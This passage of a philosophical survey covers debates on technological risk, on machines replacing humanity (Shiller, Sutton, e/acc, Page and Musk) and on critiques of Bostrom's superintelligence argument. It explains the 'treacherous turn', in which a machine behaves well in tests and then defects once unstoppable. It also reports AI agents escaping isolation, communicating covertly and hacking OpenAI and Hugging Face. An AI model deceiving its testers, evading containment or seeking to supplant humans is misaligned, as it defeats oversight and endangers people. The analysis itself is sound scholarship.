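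Later he applied the point to the hope of building a godlike machine. According to HuffPost's *Jaron Lanier, experto en informática, lanza un aviso a Silicon Valley*, he told the *Guardian* that anyone who creates a god and keeps ownership of it becomes a dictator. He can say this without believing that such a machine is possible, because its supposed owners could gain money and obedience merely from people believing in it. The danger would be greater if they did build a superintelligence that obeyed them. Solving alignment would not remove that danger, because a dictator would need a machine that does what its owner wants.

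### The replies to Joy

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid argued that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They wrote that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear reactor in every home, but that protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours then slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Consumer boycotts and protests had just disrupted the genetically modified food industry in a similar way, though it had looked unstoppable a year earlier. They accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that futurists see the first step of a path and treat the rest as trivial.

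They also thought that warning of a disaster could help prevent it. In their account, Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would lead to starvation, H. G. Wells predicted that technology would crush society, and both men helped prevent these outcomes by raising the alarm. Joy might be doing the same. This is a reason to expect people to respond to his warning, but they would still have to respond in time. Neighbours can see a reactor being built and object to it for years, but they would have much less chance to object to a self-copying machine that someone made in a private laboratory.

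Brown and Duguid added that robots could hardly learn and were nowhere near the language skills of a five-year-old. Chatbots have since made the claim about language out of date. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* excerpts a reply in which the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose the right research to give up. He wrote that people still could not agree whether cars had been good for society on balance, so they could hardly judge technologies that did not exist yet.

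Max More was much angrier. He wrote Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), in which he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". More argued that six billion people would not all give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though these are fairly easy to detect. If only responsible people gave up the technologies, the most dangerous people would take the lead in developing them. More also thought Joy ignored the people who would die without new treatments. He described ageing and death, which kill people one at a time, as the "serial extinction of humanity".

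Max More accepted that a runaway superintelligence was a danger and wanted people to think further about how to limit one. He mainly proposed that people absorb new machine abilities into their own bodies and organisations as they appeared, so that machines would never become a rival group. Like Kurzweil's version of this hope, his proposal required the merger to happen before a runaway superintelligence emerged.

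The disagreement was partly about values, so evidence about risk could not fully settle it. Max More wrote that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate without the free pursuit of knowledge and progress.

Kurzweil conceded more to Joy. He thought the technologies were inevitable, and *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) proposed ethical guidelines and oversight. He also supported what More calls "fine-grained relinquishment", in which developers give up particular dangerous designs but continue research in the field. For example, they could build nanomachines that stop working without an ingredient that is rare in nature. More approved, but warned that careless or hostile developers would not follow such rules.

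### The proactionary principle

More's broader answer was the proactionary principle, which he wrote in response to the precautionary principle. The precautionary principle appears in many environmental treaties and has no single agreed wording. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) quotes two important versions. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and places the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. The weaker Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only "serious or irreversible damage", and says that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures.

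More's first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* had seven clauses. The version of July 2005 announces nine but lists ten:

| Clause | What decision-makers must do | Contrast with precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Make those who want a restriction justify it | Wingspread makes the innovator justify the activity |
| Objectivity | Use explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate | More thinks activists exploit public fear |
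| Comprehensiveness | Compare all reasonable options, and count what people lose by abandoning a technology | More thinks supporters of precaution treat restrictions as harmless |
| Openness | Consider everyone affected and let them contribute | No obvious conflict |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary | No obvious conflict |
| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Precaution is meant for threats that are still uncertain |
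| Symmetrical treatment | Judge natural and technological risks alike, and count benefits | More thinks supporters of precaution favour nature |
| Proportionality | Restrict only if harm is both significantly probable and severe, and allow for people's ability to adapt | Wingspread has neither threshold |
| Prioritisation | Put intelligent life before other species, health before the environment, and immediate, more certain or irreversible threats before others | Wingspread does not rank threats |
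| Renewal | Arrange to revisit the decision when conditions may have changed | Neither quoted wording includes a review |

More also preferred the common law, under which people pay for the harm they cause in proportion to how foreseeable it was. This works well for harm such as a factory leak, but human extinction would leave nobody to sue or compensate.

More's argument is stronger against Wingspread than against Rio. A government cannot tell whether a measure is cost-effective without counting its costs, so Rio already requires some of the accounting he wants. The larger difference is over what to do while the evidence remains unclear, where people's interests matter. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) discusses fossil fuels, where companies gain from acting early and people whose water might be polluted gain from waiting, so each side has a reason to prefer that the burden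 of proof fall on the other.

### A halt to research on self-copying machines

Suppose governments are considering a halt to research on nanomachines that copy themselves. The machines might cure many diseases, but they might also escape and kill everyone, and nobody knows how likely this is.

Joy would support the halt if everyone could be made to join it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a halt, zero if everyone stops, and 15 per cent if only the careful laboratories stop. Attempting a halt lowers the risk only if the chance of worldwide agreement is above one in three. More thought that chance was practically zero. But if a partial halt slowed the whole field and cut the risk to 8 per cent, the attempt would be worthwhile on safety grounds even with no chance of full agreement. Much of the disagreement between Joy and More, and in later debates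 about halting work on superintelligence, depends on what a partial halt would do.

The Wingspread wording would require the researchers to show that their work was safe, which they probably could not do without doing some of it. The Rio wording would allow governments to act before the danger was certain, but they would first have to ask whether a halt was cost-effective.

The proactionary principle weighs against the halt, because the danger is hypothetical while the diseases are real. Its proportionality clause also requires a "significant" probability of harm, but More does not define "significant". With six billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to six million expected deaths. If the machines would save a million lives a year, a ten-year halt would lead to ten million deaths, and More would be right to oppose it. If the chance were one in 500, the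 expected deaths would be 12 million and the halt would save lives on balance. Nobody in 2005 could have estimated the risk precisely enough to distinguish these two probabilities. Counting future generations, which these sums leave out, would strengthen the case for a halt if it really reduced the danger.

Max More advised people to learn by acting and repair the damage afterwards, which is good advice when they can survive their mistakes. His prioritisation clause gives some weight to irreversible harm, but it also favours more certain threats over less certain ones. An uncertain risk of extinction therefore gets higher priority because it is irreversible and lower priority because it is uncertain. More (2006) also objected to restrictions on the grounds that terrorists would not submit their nanomachines to a regulator. That is true, but regulators might still make the knowledge and equipment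 harder to obtain.

Under Bostrom's 2002 advice, governments would delay self-copying machines for as long as they could and meanwhile fund ways to detect and disable them. Even a ban that some people broke could allow time to develop these defences, but a single violation before they were ready could be fatal.

Joy had already considered and rejected defences. A shield against nanomachines might consist of other nanomachines, which could malfunction and attack living things. Bostrom's plan therefore depends on finding defences that are safer than the threat and that people can build first. This seems realistic for disease, since a vaccine cannot start an epidemic the way an engineered virus can. It is harder for superintelligence, because researchers may have to build quite capable machines to test their methods of controlling them.

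## Should machines replace humanity?

Bill Joy and Max More disagreed about how much danger people should accept for the sake of progress, but both wanted humanity to survive. Other writers accept or even welcome the replacement of humans by artificial minds. Yudkowsky was close to this view in 1998, when he put the singularity ahead of humanity.

People who defend succession often claim that it is inevitable and would be good. Neither claim supports the other. Death from old age has been inevitable so far, and transhumanists do not think that makes it good. Someone who thinks succession would be good but avoidable has to persuade people to choose it.

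### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its best-known form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that humans inherit much of what makes them human, including language, skills and knowledge, through culture rather than genes. He expected machines to eventually learn all of this and improve on it, after which culture would no longer need human bodies. Moravec compared this to a theory about the origin of life, in which self-copying clay crystals made use of carbon molecules until the molecules could reproduce without the clay.

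He called the machines children because they would inherit human culture and then outgrow their parents. Humans would benefit from the machines' work for a while and then "silently fade away". In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) credits the book with inspiring a generation of people who hope for a digital future.

Much of the book's appeal comes from this comparison with a family. Parents are usually glad when their children outdo them. But children do not normally compete with their parents for the means to live, and a robot could inherit all human knowledge without inheriting any affection for humans. Moravec's other comparison, with competing species, is less comforting and had alarmed Joy.

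### Shiller's argument for replacement

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper in *Bioethics* by the philosopher Derek Shiller, does not use the family comparison. Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human faults such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
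3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. So once such creatures are possible, people should bring about the extinction of humanity and leave the resources to them.

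Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation having fewer children than the last, with the final humans living comfortably among their artificial successors. He says this would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but he does not say that people have a duty to do it or that anyone should lose the right to have children.

Shiller supports the third step by starting from the opposite case, doing great harm to future generations for a small gain now, which most people think is wrong. But a large decision, such as whether to keep burning coal, affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, most of the people suffering from a warmer climate would never have existed if their ancestors had chosen differently. The decision did not make them worse off, but it still seems wrong. Shiller thinks it must be wrong because the future contains worse lives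 than it could have, and the same reason would favour making the future better. He adds that most major policies bring both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, people could hardly justify any of them.

One way to resist Shiller's conclusion is to take a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people. On this view, nobody loses anything if the artificial creatures never exist. But it is then hard to explain what is wrong in the coal case. One can also agree that benefits to the future count for something but deny that people must make room for the best possible beings. A couple who have a happy child do nothing wrong, even if another couple could have used the same house and income to raise a happier one. Shiller shows at most that benefits to the future have some weight, but his conclusion requires them to outweigh the whole future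 of humanity.

He also has to show that living people would lose little. He attributes much of their attachment to the species to bias. John Danaher indirectly supports him in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that people's lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after they die, and that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful. If so, the last humans might have less to regret. But this is an argument for having artificial offspring, which people could do without dying out.

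### Sutton on inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In *Richard Sutton*, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons why he thinks succession is inevitable.

1. No government or shared point of view decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
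3. They will go beyond the human level and reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. Transhumanists hope for the second outcome, and because his argument allows it, a person can accept all four steps without accepting that machines will replace people.

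The first step in Sutton's argument suggests that a worldwide ban would be difficult, though countries without a common government have agreed to give up some weapons. The fourth step fits the history of humans and other animals, but it fits human politics less well, because the most intelligent people seldom run countries and power also depends on law, property and force. A superintelligence might be able to gain these sources of power too, but Sutton did not explain how.

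Sutton also gave reasons to welcome the change. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building a mind would be a great success. It would also begin a new stage in the history of the universe, after dust, stars and the planets that gave rise to life. Humans can produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, whereas designers would understand their creations and could change them. This does not describe today's large language models, whose makers cannot fully explain how they work. Sutton thinks people can choose to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

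Patel accepted the four steps but not the conclusion about how to feel. He said that Nazis were human too, and nobody would be comfortable handing the future to them. He added that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolutionary had in mind. He suggested giving machines good values, much as parents do with children. Sutton replied that most people have never had much say over who controls atom bombs or governments, and that humanity's record is poor. He warned against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first".

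Sutton agreed with Patel that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that succession is inevitable, because people could then at most consent to how it happens. He has also varied in how confident he sounds about the result. He told Patel that there could be bad outcomes, but at a talk reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* he called the result an "unalloyed good". In a February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, he recommended "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

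### Effective accelerationism

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos announced a new movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name makes fun of effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. In *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said the founders had "decided to troll them a bit".

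The founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), is more earnest. It begins with work by the physicist Jeremy England on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more energy from its surroundings. Jezos and bayeslord regard life as a result of this process, because living things capture energy and copy themselves. Intelligence helps living things find more energy, and Jezos and bayeslord count capitalism as a form of intelligence too. They infer that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and they want people to follow this "will of the universe" by speeding it up. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which they say sets them apart from transhumanists.

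They oppose central control of technology partly because of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which relates the speed of natural selection to the amount of variation in a population. Suppose half of a population leave one descendant each and the other half leave three, and the descendants take after their parents. The average number of descendants is two. In the next generation, three-quarters of the population leave three descendants each, so the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would not have changed. The theorem gives some support to letting many companies try different things. But fitness here means only the number of descendants, and a population can become fitter while its members' lives get worse.

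Even if the universe does tend towards civilisations that use more energy, it does not follow that people should help it do so. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will provide useful nutrients for the ecosystem. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, e/acc supporters answer such objections by saying that it is pointless to fight the universe because "you'll lose". Even if they are right that the outcome is inevitable, this does not show that it is good.

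The founders also discuss the worry that successors might be "zombies", intelligent but without experience. They think consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, so they reply that such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. But they do not defend the threshold, and competition cannot establish it, because an unconscious machine that did the same work on the same energy as a conscious one would be equally competitive in a market.

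Many supporters do not go this far. A contributor to *What is up with e/acc* says most of them simply like new technology and expect it to improve people's lives, though Jezos seems to want more. A defender of the movement in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to say that its members would accept a murderous AI. He points out that Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. He thinks the movement and its critics mainly disagree about whether markets alone will make AI behave well.

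### De Garis's forecast of war

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected the dispute over whether machines should replace humanity to end in a world war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called machines vastly more intelligent than people "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He called those who would want to build them Cosmists and those who would try to stop them Terrans. A third group, the Cyborgists, would hope to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. De Garis thought the Terrans would attack before the machines and cyborgs became too strong, and that late twenty-first-century weapons would kill billions of people. Even so, he leaned towards the Cosmists.

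De Garis's Terrans mainly fear that artilects will exterminate humanity, so proof that the machines were safe ought to satisfy many of them. De Garis thought such proof was impossible because minds so complex would be unpredictable. If he was right, Terrans who object only to the danger would still have reason to oppose building artilects, as would people who object to the goal itself.

The forecast also requires people to care enough about the question to fight over it, even against those who share their country or religion. They might instead compromise, for example by allowing enhancement while banning independent machines. The Terrans would also need to recognise the danger in time to start a war, but the succession Sutton describes could happen gradually, through many small decisions that nobody thought worth fighting over.

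### Larry Page and Elon Musk

The best-known argument about whether machines should succeed humanity was between Elon Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was a guest, writes in his book that the two argued about AI into the early hours at a party for Musk in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. According to Tegmark, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital minds would not destroy everything people care about. Several times Page called Musk "specieist" for treating life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon.

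Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), who spoke to two guests, also report the insult in *Ego, fear and money*. They add that Page expected humans to merge with machines, and expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won.

Musk's retort, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", appears in Walter Isaacson's biography of him, which TIME excerpted. In this version, Page asked why a machine's consciousness would be less valuable than a human's. Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, so either the two men argued about this twice or one account has the wrong year. Thier (2023) reports in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* that Musk gave Isaacson his own account of the falling-out.

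The most damaging details about Page come from Musk, who said on television in 2023 that Page wanted "a digital god", as Futurism reported. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Musk also told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a specieist (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

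Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying the purpose he had co-founded it for. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Larry Page?* notes that Page has neither confirmed nor denied the "digital god" conversation. There is good evidence that Page used the word and defended digital succession. The evidence that he did not mind humanity being wiped out is much weaker, since Tegmark describes him as confident that things would go well and worried about a military takeover of AI.

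### Being enhanced and being replaced

Musk was open to changing humans. In the same testimony, he said that his brain-implant company Neuralink was meant to make AI safer through "AI-human symbiosis". This is close to what transhumanists had promised. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes the movement's ultimate goal as becoming posthuman. To become posthuman, a person has to survive the change. If humans die out and machines replace them, the machines may have wonderful lives, but the people who hoped to live longer and better will not get to do so.

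This is the main transhumanist objection to succession, and it applies even if the machines are conscious, kind and happy. In January 2026, More still argued for AGI on the basis of what it could do for people now alive, all of whom are dying of ageing. The Mindplex reporter, another transhumanist, prefers to think of AIs as "our mind children" and as part of humanity. So the movement is divided between people who want individuals to survive and people who mainly want intelligence to continue, and better safety engineering cannot settle that disagreement.

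Shiller considered enhancing humans instead of replacing them, but rejected the idea. He argued that evolution did not make human bodies easy to repair, so starting from scratch would probably be easier. Even perfected humans would need food, space and possessions, and the same resources could support many more artificial creatures. This second reason is weaker if people can upload their minds to computers, because they would then not need farmland. But uploading is an alternative to replacement only if the person survives it.

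Moravec described how a robot surgeon might move a person's mind into a machine. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the conscious patient's brain and writes a program that does the same job. The patient can switch between the program and the living tissue to check that they feel the same. Once satisfied, the patient lets the surgeon remove the tissue, and they repeat the process with each layer until the skull is empty and the program is running in a machine. Moravec thought that the patient would survive, because a person is a pattern and a process and "the rest is mere jelly".

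Now suppose the surgeon scans the brain without damaging it and starts the program elsewhere. The patient is still on the table, and the program has all his memories. They cannot both be the original person, since from now on they will see and do different things. If the surgeon then kills the patient, it seems odd to say that he has survived. But the program is exactly the same as when the scan removed the brain, so it is hard to see how removing the brain could have let him survive.

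The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right connections to one's present memories, intentions and character. On this view, a copy has these connections, so being copied and destroyed is about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the copy is strictly the same person. Others think that a person is a living animal, or at least a particular brain, and that an upload is only a very good replica. For them, if everyone were uploaded, every human would have died and been replaced by a machine with copies of their memories.

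Gradual replacement seems to avoid the problem, because there is no moment at which the patient dies. This does not prove that the patient survives, since a child also becomes an adult without a single moment of change. But a person who accepts Moravec's or Parfit's view has reason to count uploading as a kind of enhancement. That does not support Shiller's or Sutton's case, because the successors they describe would be new designs. These successors might inherit human culture, but none would remember being a particular human, and on any of these views nobody alive today would survive as one of them.

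### Consent, experience and extinction

People outside the movement, and some within it, point out that nobody has asked the rest of humanity. Shiller and Sutton both want a voluntary transition. Shiller's plan would work only if almost everyone agreed to it for many centuries. If each generation were half the size of the one before, it would take about 33 generations for a population of eight billion to fall below one. If one person in a hundred refused, and that group doubled in each generation, it would grow from 80 million to more than eight billion within seven generations. Shiller allows for "a token number" of humans in the interests of diversity, but somebody would have to keep that number small.

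Under effective accelerationism, people would consent only as customers do. Each person might choose a better product and each company a cheaper worker, and together these choices could leave humans without influence, even though none of them would have chosen that result.

The successors might also experience nothing. Lanier's objection to treating programs as people matters more here than in a forecast of what machines can do, because unconscious machines could still run factories and colonise planets, but nobody would enjoy any of it. Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious, and he calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that anyone could know whether they are. If a world of conscious machines would be ten times as good as a human one, and a world of unconscious machines would be worth nothing, replacement would have the higher expected value when the chance of consciousness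 was above one in ten. But people could wait and learn more before making an irreversible choice, and on Shiller's own account waiting would not harm them.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement and now opposes it, regards all this as advocacy of human extinction. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes the disappearance of the human species from its disappearance without any successors. Writers who fear only the latter may count posthumans or machines as "humanity", and then say that they oppose human extinction while accepting a future without any humans like those alive now. Torres calls the willingness to see humans replaced "pro-extinctionism", and considers much of the quarrel between transhumanists and accelerationists to be a quarrel over which successors to prefer. (Torres is also one of the two authors of the wider TESCREAL critique of these movements.)

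The point about definitions is good and applies to some transhumanists as well as to Page, but it does not make all the outcomes equally bad. If every human became posthuman by choice and survived the change, the species might end without anyone dying. If Shiller's gradual plan worked, nobody would die early, but humanity would have no further descendants. If machines killed everyone, eight billion people would die. Someone who condemns only the end of the species has no basis for distinguishing these outcomes. Torres's stronger complaint is that people who would rather stay as they are could end up with little power and few resources in a world run by beings who regarded them as obsolete.

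Other critics say the idea that the best intelligence should win shows contempt for the weak. An October 2025 essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls it a version of "might makes right". That criticism is fair against anyone who argues that machines deserve the future because they would win it, but not against Shiller, who would prefer happier beings even if they were weaker.

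### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

Page's insult comes from the debate about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised "speciesism" in the 1970s as a name for giving less weight to an animal's interests because the animal is not human. He compared it to racism. He argued that if pain is equally bad for a pig and a person, it should count equally. Page extended the charge to people who discount silicon minds.

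In *What the Pope Is Telling Us*, published in Persuasion, the religious scholar Tomer Persico objects that the charge works only if the worth of humans and machines is measured on a single scale. If that scale is intelligence, machines will rank above humans, and Persico would ground human dignity in religion instead. His criticism applies to anyone who thinks more intelligent beings matter more. But in Isaacson's account, Page asked only why a conscious machine should matter less, which doesn't require ranking anyone by intelligence.

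Many transhumanists would agree with Page about this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that if two beings have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference what they are made of. Neither concludes that machines should replace people, and equal worth alone would not justify that conclusion. Parents do not have to give their child's home to a stranger's child, even though both children matter equally.

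The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of partiality for the whole species in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who come to run the Earth and conclude that it would be better to remove humans. Williams thought it would be reasonable to ask people who accepted the aliens' reasoning and sided with them, "Which side are you on?" He thought humans could act on the fact that they matter to each other, without claiming that they matter more to the universe.

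But a racist could say the same about race. Loyalty to a group does not excuse every way of treating outsiders, and "our kind" has often meant something much narrower than humanity. People who defend partiality therefore need to limit it. They might say it allows people to protect their own lives and help those close to them first, but not to enslave or torture anyone else.

With that limit, the charge of speciesism does little to support succession. Machines that do not exist have no interests, so people who decline to build their successors do not discriminate against them. Shiller can still say that the world will be worse than it could have been, but that repeats his argument about future generations and needs all his other premises. The charge has much more force once conscious machines exist. The fact that they were made of silicon would hardly justify switching them off for convenience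 or working them without limit. If there were billions of them, humans would also find it difficult to justify keeping nearly all the Earth's resources for themselves. People who want to keep the future human therefore have a reason to be careful about creating such machines.

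## Philosophers and sceptics on Bostrom's Superintelligence

People who argue about succession assume that humans can build minds far more capable than their own. Many philosophers, computer scientists and writers deny this or think it too remote to matter. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, became their common target. The book brought an argument from the transhumanist mailing lists to university departments, newspapers and the heads of technology companies.

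Some critics think the idea of superintelligence is itself confused. They dispute what words such as "intelligence" and "goal" can mean when applied to a machine, so a more powerful machine would not by itself prove them wrong. Others forecast what machines will be able to do, and the machines of 2026 are evidence for or against those forecasts. Many critics do both, and a critic whose forecast fails may still be right about the concept.

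### Bostrom's argument

The central argument of the book runs roughly as follows.

1. People will probably build a machine with human-level general intelligence at some point, and a superintelligence would probably follow, perhaps very quickly.
2. If it came quickly, the first superintelligence might get far enough ahead of every rival to decide what happens to the world.
3. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
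4. Most final goals give a machine reasons to stay in existence, keep its goal unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. He calls this instrumental convergence.
5. Humans are made of useful material, depend on much more of it, and might try to switch the machine off.
6. So unless its makers manage to give the first superintelligence a goal that protects people, it may well destroy them.

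The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. This is enough to answer the young Yudkowsky, who expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is right and do it, but it does not show that a terrible goal is likely. To argue that, Bostrom relies on the difficulty of writing down everything people value, and on a problem he calls the treacherous turn. A machine with a bad goal has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it. It could pass every test and then act differently once nobody could stop it. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of safety, which also makes Bostrom's worry hard to test by watching what machines do.

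The fourth step has exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal is to switch itself off. Bostrom thought modest goals were less safe than they seem. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to build more equipment and check again.

In Bostrom's *Science AMA Series* (2014), a public question session, a reader asked how anyone could guess what a superintelligence would be like. The reader said that a bear writing about superbears would give them bigger claws and would never think of a human being. Instrumental convergence partly answers this objection, because it predicts what a superintelligence would need without predicting its final goals. Similarly, a beginner at chess cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure that the grandmaster will not give up the queen for nothing.

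### Chalmers on the intelligence explosion

Four years before the book appeared, the philosopher David Chalmers set out the first step of its argument more carefully. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) starts from Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine and rebuilds it so that a reader can reject one premise at a time. Chalmers used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse.

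1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise is conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers supported the first premise partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. For the second, he argued that people would probably create AI by a method they could extend. Programmers can usually improve a program by doing more of what they did before, but parents have no similar way to produce a more intelligent child.

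The third premise is the weakest. It requires what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 50 generations the machines are 117 times as intelligent as the first, on whatever scale is used. If instead a gain of 10 per cent allows a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines keep improving for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent above their starting point.

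Chalmers thought that denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis. He drew on human history to support it. Alan Turing's brain cannot have differed very much from an average one, yet Turing could design things that an average person could not.

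That comparison is between two people working at the same time, so it does not answer Hanson's objection that the easy improvements come first. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His evidence includes a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the number of transistors on a chip went on doubling about every two years only because the industry kept adding researchers. By the 2010s, each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a single slow stage, such as building a chip factory, can hold up the whole process no matter how fast the other stages become.

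Bostrom's book treats the speed at which a machine improves as the design effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Bloom's figures show the difficulty rising. But an AI that could do research could also be copied thousands of times, and the effort might then rise faster than the difficulty. The copies would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so Thorstad's point about slow stages probably matters more than his point about ideas getting harder to find.

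In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers can use an improved compiler to compile itself, and the new copy runs faster. Repeating this gains nothing, because the second copy is the same as the first. Chiang is right that applying a program to itself is not enough to produce endless improvement. But a compiler cannot devise a better way to compile, whereas the machine in Good's argument can by definition do whatever a human designer does.

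### Searle on machines without motives

John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in October 2014. He thought the supposed danger made no sense, not just that it was exaggerated or far off. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as saying that superintelligent computers "have, literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

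Searle based this on a distinction between two kinds of fact. A mountain exists whatever people think about it, but a piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money. He thought consciousness was like the mountain and computation was like money. COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)* summarises his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and displays 4, which means nothing until a person interprets it. If computation requires an interpreter, a computer cannot have a goal of its own and so cannot decide to kill anyone.

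The usual reply is that Bostrom's argument does not require machines to have goals in Searle's sense. Bostrom means only that a machine's actions reliably push the world towards some result. A chess program can beat people even though, as far as anyone knows, it does not want to win. Searle accepted this about chess and about flying aeroplanes, but insisted that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which is sympathetic to him, likewise tells readers not to fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". Bostrom's paperclip machine, however, would be dangerous without having any malice.

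Pietarinen, a philosopher who defends Searle, argues that Bostrom wrongly treats meaning as something that exists without minds to interpret it. Perhaps Bostrom does, but a computer's output can have effects even if it has no meaning. For example, a computer can steer a missile into a building when nobody is reading its display.

Events in July 2026 are a less hypothetical example of the same point. OpenAI was running a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to Singal (2026), in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the agents found ways to communicate and hacked both OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The people at Hugging Face would have had to deal with the break-in even if, as Searle could argue, the agents intended none of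 it.

In *Searle vs Bostrom Crucial Considerations for EA AI Work*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worried that if Searle was right, many people were wasting their time on AI risk. That does not follow, for the reason just given. Searle's view matters much more to someone like Shiller, who would hand the Earth to artificial minds because of the good lives they would lead.

### Kelly on the single scale

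Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, is enthusiastic about technology and expects many new kinds of machine mind. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he objected to the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence at the top. He thinks minds are bundles of different abilities. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly argued that if there is no single scale, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

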